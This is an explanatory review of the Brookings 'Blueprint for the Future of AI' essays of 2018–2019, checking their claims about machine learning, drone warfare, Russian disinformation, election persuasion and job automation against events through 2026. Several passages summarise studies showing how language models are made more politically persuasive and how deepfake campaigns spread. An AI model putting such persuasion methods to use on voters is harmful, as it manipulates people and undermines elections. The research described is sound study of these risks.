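# The Brookings essay series "A Blueprint for the Future of AI," 2018–2019

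## What the series was, who wrote it and what it meant by AI

The Brookings Institution, a nonprofit public policy think tank in Washington, D.C., published the essay series "A Blueprint for the Future of AI" in 2018 and 2019. Scholars from across the institution each examined how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect their own field, such as war, elections, schools or energy. They wrote more for policymakers than for engineers, three to four years before ChatGPT made it common to talk with a machine.

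John Allen and Darrell West, two senior people at Brookings, laid the groundwork for the series. Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, had become its president in November 2017, according to the author biography for *Turning Point*, a book on AI that he and West later wrote. West, a political scientist, directed the Governance Studies program. On April 24, 2018, they published *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, which surveyed AI in many sectors and recommended policies. On June 12, West told a Brookings conference (2018) with a dozen expert speakers that AI was already in use in health care, transportation, education and defense. Essays in the Blueprint series were appearing by October.

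In the introduction, *A blueprint for the future of AI*, Allen called the series part of "a new effort" and gave every paper the same brief, which was to take an emerging technology and an important policy issue, then set out the new challenges and some possible policies. The brief covered more than AI, since Allen also mentioned robotics, gene editing and quantum computing. Allen asked for no common definition of AI and no joint recommendations, and Brookings publishes each paper as the view of its authors alone. The essays therefore don't represent a Brookings position on AI and are better read as a sample of what policy specialists expected.

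### The essays

Brookings's page for the series doesn't name the authors or say how many essays there are, so the way to tell whether an essay belongs is to check the editor's note at the top. The page does highlight the uneven effect of automation on different parts of the country, which Mark Muro wrote about, and the software that assigns children to public schools, which is the subject of *The opportunities and risks of K-12 student placement algorithms*. The news site InsideSources reports that Matt Kasman and John Valant wrote that essay and that it was published in February 2019.

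Joshua Meltzer's *The impact of artificial intelligence on international trade* also belongs to the series, since it carries the Blueprint note. Its footnotes cite a web page that Meltzer visited on November 26, 2018, and a blog repost dates from December, which leaves a window of about five weeks for its publication.

The same note appears on two essays about finance, Makada Henry-Nickie's *How artificial intelligence affects financial consumers* and Aaron Klein's *Credit denial in the age of AI*, and on *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* by Ryan Hass and Zach Balin, which China Daily dates to early January 2019. Two essays are about education, Elizabeth Mann Levesque's *The role of AI in education and the changing US workforce*, which the blog Big Education Ape reposted on October 21, 2018, and Allen's *Why we need to rethink education in the artificial intelligence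 age*. West's *What is artificial intelligence?* and Chris Meserole's *What is machine learning?* are primers on the technology. A course reading list on H2O (2020), a site for open casebooks, dates Meserole's to October 4, 2018.

| Author | Date ("by" = no later than) | Subject, with the main proposal or claim |
|---|---|---|
| West | 2018–2019 | What AI is; designers should build human values into it |
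| West | 2018–2019 | How companies should handle the ethics of AI |
| Meserole | October 4, 2018 | How machine learning works and where it fails |
| Levesque | By October 21, 2018 | Education for a workforce that AI is changing |
| Meltzer | Late 2018 | Trade; rules should keep data moving across borders and protect source code |
| Alina Polyakova | By early January 2019 | Russia; cheap AI tools will make disinformation harder to counter |
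| Elaine Kamarck | By early January 2019 | Elections; AI could persuade swing voters one by one, in real time |
| Hass and Balin | Early January 2019 | US–China relations; the two governments should talk regularly about AI |
| Allen | By February 12, 2019 | Education; the United States is in a technology race and must rethink its schools |
| Kasman and Valant | February 2019 | School placement; cities should state their goals and publish the algorithm's code |
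| Michael O'Hanlon | 2018–2019 | The future of war |
| Jennifer Cohen and Homi Kharas | 2018–2019 | Global development |
| David Victor | 2018–2019 | Energy and climate |
| Mark Muro | 2018–2019 | Automation's uneven effect on US regions |
| Henry-Nickie | 2018–2019 | AI in consumer finance |
| Klein | 2018–2019 | Lending; credit law from the 1970s needs an overhaul |

The series' essay on cities, *Artificial intelligence in America's digital city*, urges local leaders to agree on which problems they want technology to solve before they buy any. It refers readers to Meserole's primer for the technical background. Contributors draw on each other's work in several other places, as Hass and Balin do with Kamarck and Polyakova.

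### The AI Governance series and the AIET Initiative

Other Brookings papers on AI are often attributed to the Blueprint series, an easy mistake because Brookings introduced its AI Governance series in similar words. Allen introduced the Blueprint essays by writing that new technologies were "upending everything from transportation to manufacturing to health care." Brookings describes AI in the AI Governance series as "upending everything from education and transportation to health care and finance." The two projects are separate. West leads the AI Governance series, which includes authors from inside and outside Brookings and covers rules and norms for AI itself. The Blueprint authors started with a policy field and considered how AI would affect it. A health care paper from November 2019 and Cameron Kerry's *Protecting Privacy in an AI-Driven World* (2020) both belong to the AI Governance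 series.

The notes on those two papers also mention the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (AIET Initiative), through which Brookings coordinates its AI research. The notes on the Blueprint essays mention only Brookings. Brookings gives no founding date in its current description of the initiative's work. The initiative existed by November 2019, when the health care paper came out, but it is unclear whether it existed in the fall of 2018. Nothing in the Blueprint notes suggests that it commissioned the series.

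Meserole also served as the initiative's deputy director, according to a biography at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The initiative is still active. In January 2025, Brookings appointed Elham Tabassi, until then chief AI advisor at the federal standards agency NIST, to direct it (Brookings 2025).

### US policy in 2018 and 2019

When the first essays appeared, the federal government had a research plan for AI from the Obama administration but no declared national strategy. China had published its strategy in July 2017, with the goals of catching up in AI by 2020, achieving major breakthroughs by 2025 and becoming a global leader by 2030. Hass and Balin write that this alarmed Washington, where officials responded with tighter screening of foreign investment, closer scrutiny of Chinese academics and targeted tariffs. Calls for an American plan followed, including one from the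 Center for Data Innovation (2018), another think tank. It wanted a national strategy with separate plans for sectors such as health care, transportation and education, and saw defense as a key area for the government's own use of AI.

In June 2018, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to move AI from scattered research projects into use across the armed services. The White House followed on February 11, 2019, when President Trump signed an executive order, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence." The order established the American AI Initiative, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Snapshot* of federal AI policy. It directed agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, give researchers more access to data and computing power, and help workers learn new skills, but it provided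 no new money. Contributors who published in 2018 were therefore advising a government that had not yet said what it wanted from AI, which may be why so many of the essays begin by explaining why the subject matters.

### West's three qualities

West opens the primer by complaining that people, including business leaders, don't agree on what AI is, and that Hollywood's killer robots have taken the place of a shared definition. West borrows a working definition of AI as machines that respond to a stimulus as people would, given the human capacity for thought, judgment and intention, and adds three qualities from the earlier paper with Allen.

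- **Intentionality.** The system makes decisions, often from live data, where an ordinary machine can only give a fixed response. A self-driving car combines readings from its sensors and decides whether to brake or change lanes.
- **Intelligence.** The system finds patterns in data and applies them to a practical problem. West's example is software that assigns pupils to schools by neighborhood, preference and interests.
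- **Adaptability.** The system adjusts as conditions change. One car meets a pothole or a traffic jam and passes the information to the cars behind it.

The first of these, intentionality, is a weaker requirement than it sounds. West also counts a building that turns down the heating when its sensors detect an empty room, and a simple rule can do that. The intentionality West describes is mostly the designer's intention, carried out by a machine that reacts to its surroundings. This loose definition suits West's argument that responsibility lies with the people who write the software, and the primer ends with six measures for organizations, from hiring ethicists to keeping audit trails.

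West makes two errors about the history of AI. He says IBM's Watson beat people at chess, but that was Deep Blue, an earlier IBM machine; Watson won a television quiz. He also describes the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, as a test of whether a machine can solve reasoning puzzles as well as a human. Turing proposed a test of conversation, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The second error is telling in a primer from 2018, when most policy writers did not expect AI to have its main effect through conversation.

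### Meserole on machine learning

Meserole's primer is the more technical of the two and has aged better as an explanation. Early researchers tried to write down the rules of reasoning for a computer to follow. In machine learning, the software instead derives its own rules from data. Meserole's central idea is that much of what people call intelligence consists of estimating how likely something is. Recognizing a friend, for example, means unconsciously judging how likely it is that one has seen this face before.

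Meserole works through the example of a program that detects faces in pictures. It uses a deep neural network, which is a stack of layers, each with thousands of small calculating units called neurons. Neurons in the first layer respond to lines and curves, and those in the second respond to combinations of these, such as corners and circles. In a later layer, a neuron may respond to a dark circle inside a white one, as in an eye. The last layer detects larger arrangements, such as two eyes and a nose, and the program uses its output to calculate the probability that the picture contains a face.

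No one specifies which features the units should detect. The strengths of the connections between units start as guesses, and training improves them. Suppose the network puts the chance of a face at 30 percent for a picture that does show one. The training procedure adjusts the connections slightly to raise that estimate, then moves on to the next picture. After many rounds, the units detect features that help identify faces. Meserole writes that the researcher only supplies the images and a few settings, but for a detector like this one, somebody must also mark which pictures contain faces. Meltzer's trade essay does mention labels, distinguishing labeled data from raw data in which the software must find patterns unaided.

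Because a network learns from its training data, it reproduces any bias in that data and does badly on cases the data did not include. People can also trick it, for instance with a few stickers that stop it from recognizing a stop sign. Robots had further trouble because errors in their estimates compound. To pick up a shirt, for example, a robot must estimate its weight, friction and changing shape. Meserole saw a firmer limit in reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error toward a goal. A person has to define the goal, so in Meserole's view no such system could ever decide whether US foreign policy should put security or economic development first, because that is a moral and political question. Better software would not change this, because the limit concerns who has the standing to choose.

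The school placement essay fits this account poorly. Kasman and Valant describe deferred acceptance, a procedure from a 1962 paper by the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. Families rank schools, and the program first considers every child for their first choice. If a school has too few seats, the program provisionally keeps the children with the highest priority, using lottery numbers to break ties. A child who misses out gets full consideration at the next school on their list, and can displace a child who ranked that school first. The rounds continue until nobody is left to move. The procedure doesn't learn from data, so by Meserole's definition it isn't machine learning, yet West uses school assignment to illustrate the "intelligence" of AI. In practice the series used "AI" for almost any software that makes decisions people used to make. This usage is loose but makes some sense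 for policy, since a parent who wants to know why a child didn't get a place has the same question whichever kind of program made the decision.

### Language systems

In their primers, neither West nor Meserole foresees a general-purpose language system that can write, answer questions and take on many kinds of task. West's nearest example is a digital assistant that reads emails and schedules appointments. Meserole devotes a section to language and predicts "a ceiling" for systems built on deep learning, arguing that such a network only learns which words go together. It can find that "king" and "queen" are related without understanding royalty or gender. Meserole writes that an AI companion like the one in the film *Her* would require "a breakthrough well beyond what a deep neural network can deliver."

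The same section of Meserole's primer contains a good clue that the method could do more. It reports that researchers had trained a network on Amazon reviews and were surprised to find that it had learned, without being trained to, grammar and a way to tell praise from complaint. OpenAI ran that experiment in 2017, and trained the network only to predict the next character of a review. In June 2018, four months before the primer came out, OpenAI published its first GPT model, which applied much the same idea to a large collection of books. ChatGPT descends from that model. Today's large language models are still deep neural networks that estimate the probability of the next piece of text, so if the method has a limit, it is far higher than Meserole thought.

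Meserole was more careful about whether statistics alone could produce a machine with general intelligence. The primer calls the answer very unclear and finds the skeptics "at least somewhat compelling," but argues that policymakers needn't wait for an answer because the algorithms of 2018 already gave them enough to deal with. Meltzer's trade essay also concentrates on current AI. It separates narrow AI, such as translation services, chatbots and self-driving cars, from general AI that would outdo people at every task. It places general AI "in the distant future" and discusses only narrow AI from then on.

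## War, disinformation and elections

Russia is the main adversary in all three of the Blueprint essays on conflict. Michael O'Hanlon imagines a war over a Baltic village. Alina Polyakova expects AI-generated propaganda, and Elaine Kamarck describes Russian interference in the 2016 US election and future campaigns in which AI does the persuading. Polyakova and Kamarck borrow the word "hyperwar" from the West–Allen paper, where it means war at machine speed. West and Allen argue that the side that decides and acts fastest generally wins, so AI is valuable wherever it saves time. O'Hanlon doesn't use the word, and his essay is more about large numbers of cheap weapons than about speed.

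### O'Hanlon's Baltic crisis

In *The role of AI in future warfare*, O'Hanlon, a defense scholar at Brookings, imagines Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms seizing a small farming village in eastern Estonia or Latvia some time before 2040, supposedly to protect Russian speakers. Both countries belong to NATO, so the United States has a duty to defend them, but retaking the village could require a deployment on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War. Russia would hope the allies become divided over whether to attempt it.

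The quickest way in would be by sea, through ports such as Riga and Tallinn. O'Hanlon estimates how many armed underwater drones Russia would need to make Riga too dangerous to approach. The water near the port is about 40 miles wide. The drones would wait in a line across it, three to five miles offshore, where the depth of 100 feet or more would hide them. O'Hanlon assumes that each drone, like a US Mark 48 torpedo, could typically lock on to a target from 4,000 yards, or about 2.3 miles. One drone every five miles would nearly cover the line, but he prefers one per mile so that several can attack the same ship. Each line would then have 40 drones, and a ship crossing it would come within range of four or five of them. Russia would want several lines, plus spares to replace drones that fail or that NATO destroys. O'Hanlon estimates that this would take 200 to 500 drones in all, costing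 no more than several hundred million dollars.

The geometry is sound, but the price is little more than a guess. If "several hundred million" means $300 million to $500 million, each drone would have to cost between $600,000 and $2.5 million. The essay's nearest comparison is a drug smugglers' boat that carries ten tons and costs less than $1 million. O'Hanlon also doesn't say how many lines he has in mind. Without spares, 200 to 500 drones would fill between five and twelve lines. His conclusion would hold even at five times the price, though, because Russia could still afford the drones.

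NATO could bomb the drones before Russia released them, hunt them with its own drones, or jam their communications. To counter jamming, Russia could deploy more drones than it needed and program them to change position occasionally, without any central computer knowing where the gaps were. NATO could also land in France, Germany or the Netherlands and drive east, but that would take time and expose its convoys to air attack. O'Hanlon still expects NATO to win a non-nuclear war, but with heavier losses and a worrying risk of escalation. He leaves the policy options to *The Senkaku Paradox*, a book he was then writing.

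The war in Ukraine has since tested several of these ideas against Russian forces. Ukraine has almost no navy, yet it drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the Ukrainian coast with missiles and explosive boats that reportedly cost about $250,000 each. In December 2025, Ukraine's security service said an underwater drone had hit a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, though Russia denied any damage. O'Hanlon had also imagined small quadcopters destroying jets at air bases and special forces carrying drones into enemy territory. Ukraine combined the two on June 1, 2025, when it launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials put the number at about 20.

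O'Hanlon's date of 2040 therefore looks too cautious for cheap drones. He was less accurate about how much they would depend on AI. People steered Ukraine's boats and most of its aerial drones remotely, and when jamming cut the radio links, both sides often connected drones to their operators by fiber-optic cable. Software that guides a drone on the last stretch to its target has also spread, but nothing in the war so far resembles a minefield that rearranges itself. His brief prediction about hacking involved more AI. He expected automated attacks that keep adjusting to the defenses they meet, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to carry out most of the steps in a spying campaign.

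In 2026 the most prominent reports of military AI were about choosing targets, which O'Hanlon hardly discusses. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, describes the US military's use of Maven, a Palantir system. Maven grew out of the Pentagon project that prompted Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI weapons. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, it helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

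This is much closer to West and Allen's hyperwar than to O'Hanlon's Baltic scenario. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision. But at that pace, much depends on how long the human has to look and whether anyone has checked how old the intelligence is.

### Polyakova on the weapons of a weak state

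Polyakova's essay notes that Russia produced less than 2 percent of the world's output and that its government spent an estimated $12.5 million a year on AI research, while the Pentagon spent $7.4 billion on AI and related fields. She concludes that Russia won't lead in AI and will instead adapt what companies have already built, as it did with Facebook's advertising tools in 2016. She calls this "AI-driven asymmetric warfare," in which a weaker state uses cheap AI tools against stronger ones, chiefly for disinformation.

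To show how cheap this can be, she lists what Russia spent on the 2016 operation.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| The Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St. Petersburg, over two years | $3,000,000 |
| Facebook ads | $100,000 |
| A scouting trip to the United States by two agents in 2014 | $50,000 |
| Google ads | $4,700 |
| Sum of the priced items | $3,154,700 |

The largest figure is an estimate based on other estimates. The agency's budget was about $1.25 million a month in 2016, and roughly a tenth of its staff worked on the English-language operation. A tenth of the budget is $125,000 a month, or $3 million over two years, assuming the earlier months cost as much as those in 2016. Polyakova puts the whole operation at around $4 million. After the items she prices, about $845,000 remains for those she doesn't, including some 36,000 automated Twitter accounts and the hacking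 of the Democratic National Committee and the Clinton campaign. The true total could be well above $4 million and still be very small for a state. Her claim that the money "produced high returns" has weaker support. Her evidence is that the agency's content reached 125 million Americans on Facebook, but many of them may have scrolled past it.

Polyakova warned of fake video and audio, chat systems that manipulate people's feelings, and propaganda aimed at precisely chosen audiences. She expected deepfakes (AI-made fakes of real people) to replace the false articles and memes of 2016, because video spreads easily by phone and people who can't read can still watch it. She also expected deepfakes to be hard to detect, since the software that makes them keeps learning to produce more realistic ones.

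This has happened much as she described. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) describes Storm-1516, a Russian operation that films actors and uses AI to give them other people's faces. On October 20, 2026, a new account on X posted two videos with a fabricated accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Fifteen suspected bots shared them at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings reposted one of the videos, which had about 857,000 views within a day. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

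View counts are an unreliable measure of audience size, however. Another Russian network, Matryoshka, posted deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) reports that such clips could gain 200,000 views in an hour and then abruptly stop gaining them, with almost no likes or reposts, because fake engagement had inflated the numbers.

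The evidence on chat systems supports Polyakova's general fear but not her account of how they work. She pointed to an "emotional chatting machine" that Chinese researchers built in 2017, and expected such systems to learn a person's weaknesses and exploit them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk about politics with 19 language models. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values, or to listen sympathetically as a doorstep canvasser might, did worse than that baseline. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The study did not test whether a chatbot could coax secrets out of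 an intelligence officer, the use Polyakova had in mind for high-value targets.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average in the same experiments. This weakens the case for Polyakova's third danger, "precision propaganda," in which software sorts voters by their tastes and attitudes and sends each group its own message. But choosing whom to target is a separate task from tailoring the message. One of her examples, a campaign to discourage voting in the most vulnerable districts, could work with the same message for everyone.

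Hackenburg and colleagues also provide the best support for Polyakova's starting point. They took a small model that anyone can download and trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of its possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a much larger commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024. A state with little money and no AI industry could do the same.

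Polyakova did not foresee that chatbots would also spread disinformation to people who had simply asked a question. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim the morning after the Talarico videos appeared. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, explains why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. When a claim is new, nobody has yet published a rebuttal, so a chatbot that searches for it finds mostly the claim itself. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this by accident.

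Polyakova proposed deterrence in two steps. First, the US government would close the knowledge gap between policymakers and the technology industry. She wanted the Defense Innovation Unit, which funds new technology for the Pentagon, to develop tools against fake video. She also wanted Congress to order a review of how prepared each agency was and what kind of attack would call for a response. Second, senior officials and intelligence agencies would tell Russia and other governments what consequences they would face for an AI-enabled attack. She didn't specify those consequences, a serious omission given that she also reported that sanctions had failed to change Russian behavior. Such a threat also requires proof of who is responsible for an attack, which she expected to become harder to get.

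The government has since moved away from her first step. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, James Lindsay writes that the Trump administration had scaled back its efforts against foreign disinformation before the 2026 midterms. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing officials and others, that federal cooperation with states and companies had also weakened.

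Despite this, there is little sign that the disinformation changed many votes. The Singapore news outlet CNA (2026) came to the same view nine days after the midterms, and cites experts who think the real harm may be deeper divisions and lost trust. Russian operations may also have modest aims. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents Clemson University research that traced Storm-1516's invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. It describes campaigns that try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. Polyakova had feared that the line between fact and fiction would "cease to exist." Getting people to search for a false story is a much smaller effect, but a more plausible one to achieve with $4 million.

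### Kamarck on elections

Kamarck, a political scientist and a member of the Democratic National Committee, takes the term "soft power" from Joseph Nye, who used it to mean getting others to want what you want without coercing them. In *Malevolent soft power, AI, and the threat to democracy*, she applies it to Russia's 2016 campaign, which she believes aimed to destroy faith in democracy. She concentrates on Russia's attempts to turn African Americans and Bernie Sanders's supporters against Hillary Clinton. According to the US indictment of the Internet Research Agency, a fake account called Woke Blacks told its followers that they would be better off not voting, and another, Blacktivist, bought Instagram ads for the third-party candidate Jill Stein.

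To show that the attempt mattered, Kamarck compares Clinton's vote with Barack Obama's four years earlier in three counties with many Black voters.

| County | Fall in Democratic votes, 2012 to 2016 | Trump's margin in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Wayne (Detroit), Michigan | 76,402 | 10,704 |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 43,616 | 22,748 |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | 4,781 | 44,292 |

In Wayne County, Obama won 595,846 votes and Clinton 519,444, a difference seven times Trump's margin in Michigan. Kamarck accepts that Clinton lacked Obama's appeal. But Black turnout had risen in 2000 and 2004, when the Democrats nominated Al Gore and John Kerry, two white men without much charisma. She reasons that something else must have been at work in 2016 and calls Russia "a likely suspect."

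The Democratic vote in Wayne County fell by enough to decide Michigan, but the figures don't establish why. The county has voters of every race, and any of them could have lowered the Democratic total by moving away, staying home, choosing a third party or switching to Trump. The argument is also weakened by Philadelphia, where the Democratic vote hardly changed even though the Russian accounts addressed a national audience. Local causes probably explain part of the difference. Wisconsin, for example, first applied its voter ID law in a presidential election in 2016. To blame Russia, Kamarck would need to know who saw the messages and whether they behaved differently from similar people who didn't see them.

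*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) came closer to such a test. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans, who needed little persuading, saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's votes. They also found no link between exposure and Clinton supporters abstaining or moving to a third party, the effect Kamarck suspected.

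This makes her theory less likely but doesn't refute it. The data are observational and cover only Twitter, while the Blacktivist ads ran on Instagram, and the sample is far too small to isolate Black voters in Detroit. Eady and colleagues calculate that exposure probably moved the vote toward Trump by less than 0.7 percentage points. They compare this with his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win, but by the totals in Kamarck's table he won Michigan by only about 0.24 percent of the two-party vote. The study therefore can't rule out an effect large enough to matter in Michigan, though its best estimate is a shift of 0.18 points away from Trump.

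The second half of Kamarck's essay, on AI, has aged better than the first. In 2016 a campaign had to identify its wavering voters and then send them a message. Kamarck imagines an automated voice that does both in one phone call. When a voter mentions considering a third party, it immediately replies that this would waste a vote or, if a hostile power is behind the call, claims that Clinton made money selling arms to terrorists. It records which reply worked and uses it on the next voter. Kamarck compares this to high-frequency trading and cites hyperwar to explain why speed would matter in the last days of a campaign.

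Language models can now hold such a conversation. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a *Nature* study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result may not carry over to a real campaign.

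*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. It moved opinion 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. When the researchers limited the AI to the speed and message length of a human, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching vanished. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Kamarck's analogy with hyperwar was therefore a good one, although she had expected AI to win by finding the right thing to say, and it won by saying more in the time available.

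In the conversations that the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is a reason to worry most about the final days before a vote, as Kamarck did. But people must first agree to talk, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is easier to arrange in a paid survey than on a voter's phone. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) also reports a contrary result, in which a chatbot persuaded people no better than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, which a campaign can show to many people who would never chat with a machine.

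Kamarck's other two scenarios are a fake video of a candidate released 48 hours before the polls open, and AI that alters vote totals too subtly for anyone to notice. The Talarico videos came two weeks before Election Day, just after early voting had begun in Texas. Talarico won, as Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, though one race isn't enough to show that such videos never work. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, told reporters in October 2026 that there was no sign of foreign interference with the mechanics of voting, NPR reported. US intelligence agencies also found no evidence of successful foreign interference in 2024, according to Matishak (2026) in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*. Reviews of earlier elections suggest this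 is because foreign governments thought tampering with votes was difficult and influence campaigns were more effective.

Kamarck calls her seven remedies "somewhat unsatisfactory," and some of them are. She doubts that regulation can get past the First Amendment, and on protecting the vote she describes the danger but doesn't propose a safeguard such as paper ballots. She also wants stronger parties, more intelligence work and lessons in judging the news. Her most original proposal is to require campaigns to report dirty tricks, even those that help them. Parties could withhold money from candidates who stay silent, or the law could make silence a crime. She had helped write a milder, voluntary version for the Democratic National Committee in August 2018.

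Kamarck's remaining remedy is to keep people in the system, both to talk to voters and to judge what is true. The case for using people to talk to voters looks weaker now that a chatbot has beaten professional canvassers, although it did so in writing and not on the doorstep. The case for using people to judge what is true has held up better. Kamarck doubted that an algorithm could rate news sites alone, and her example was NewsGuard, then a new company that employed former journalists to do it. Eight years later, NewsGuard caught the chatbots repeating the lie about Talarico.

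## Jobs, schools, energy and poorer countries

Mark Muro, who studies regional economies at Brookings, thought office computers and industrial robots had influenced the 2016 election. In *Countering the geographical impacts of automation*, he described a country divided between large cities full of digital work and smaller places that had fallen behind. He expected AI to widen the gap.

### Muro's map of automation

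Muro writes that from 1980 to 2016, machines mostly replaced routine work such as assembly and clerical tasks, which tended to pay middling wages. Employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and slumped in between. Some of the largest shifts into low-paid service jobs happened in places that had a lot of routine work in 1980, including Detroit with its car plants and New York with its millions of clerks. Raleigh, North Carolina, with its universities and hospitals, changed less.

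There was no history to measure for the AI period, so the essay used estimates from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. The longer report behind the essay, *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, 2019), explains the calculation. McKinsey scored about 800 occupations on their automation potential, the share of their current tasks that machines could do with technology that had already been demonstrated. The Brookings team then averaged these scores for each area, weighting each occupation by the number of local people who worked in it. If 60 percent of a town's workers have jobs that score 70 percent and the rest have jobs that score 20 percent, the town scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20, or 50 percent.

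| Metro area | Automation potential |
|---|---|
| Kokomo, Indiana, and Hickory, North Carolina | Over 50 percent, and as high as 55 |
| Toledo, Ohio | 50 percent |
| Greensboro–High Point, North Carolina | 49 percent |
| San Jose, California | 40 percent |
| Washington, D.C. | 39 percent |

The lowest-paid jobs had the highest automation potential, largely because McKinsey expected automation to spread to food service and office administration. The average potential was 24 percent for occupations that require a bachelor's degree and 55 percent for all others.

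Muro concluded that the disruption would be worst in the Heartland, a group of 19 mostly inland states. The evidence for this is thin, since those states had an average score of 47 percent, compared with 45 percent for the rest of the country. The method also ignores everything local except the mix of jobs. A bookkeeper in Kokomo gets the same score as one in Washington, even if the Washington employer buys the software ten years earlier. Nor does a high score necessarily mean that a place will fall behind. New York had a lot of routine work in 1980, yet Muro counts it among the places that later pulled ahead of the rest.

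### Why the scores are not forecasts of job losses

A job is a bundle of tasks, so a score of 50 percent doesn't mean that half the jobs will disappear. A worker who loses some tasks to a machine may do more of the others. Cash machines took over simple transactions, but banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Lower prices can also increase demand, as when mechanical looms made cloth so cheap that the number of textile jobs rose. The scores leave out new kinds of work, although occupations with new job titles accounted for half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007.

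Muro and colleagues count 36 million US jobs, a quarter of the total, in which machines could do more than 70 percent of the tasks. They call their figures an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one." They admit that the 70 percent cutoff is mostly arbitrary and that their own statistical tests supported one between 75 and 85 percent, which would have produced a smaller number.

The Brookings team was less cautious about timing. McKinsey expected adoption to pick up by 2045 and to finish no earlier than 2065, and the team took this to mean that the country had generations to prepare. In May 2026, Meta laid off 8,000 people and gave its pivot to AI as the reason, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). Critics suspect some technology companies of blaming AI for their overhiring, but few people now think AI's effects on jobs are decades away.

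### The threat to better-paid work

Muro conceded that AI might start to affect better-paid, less routine jobs. In a footnote, he credits the idea to unpublished research by the economist Michael Webb, who compared the wording of AI patents with descriptions of what people do at work. If many patents describe software that diagnoses disease, for example, occupations that involve diagnosis score high for exposure to AI.

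A November 2019 study by Muro, Maxim and Whiton, based on Webb's data, reversed the earlier pattern. Workers with bachelor's degrees were more than five times as exposed to AI as those with only a high school diploma, according to Lewis Silkin's *What jobs are affected by AI* (2019), a law firm's summary. Workers with graduate or professional degrees were almost four times as exposed. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because McKinsey scored automation of every kind, including robots and ordinary software, while Webb looked only at AI. But the Blueprint essay had presented the McKinsey scores as a picture of the "AI era."

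In February 2025, Muro, Shriya Methkupally and Molly Kinder published a Brookings analysis of generative AI, which produces text and images. The most exposed places were also different, and San Jose, one of the safest large metro areas in the Blueprint essay, was now among them.

Employment figures have since moved toward the second study's findings. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

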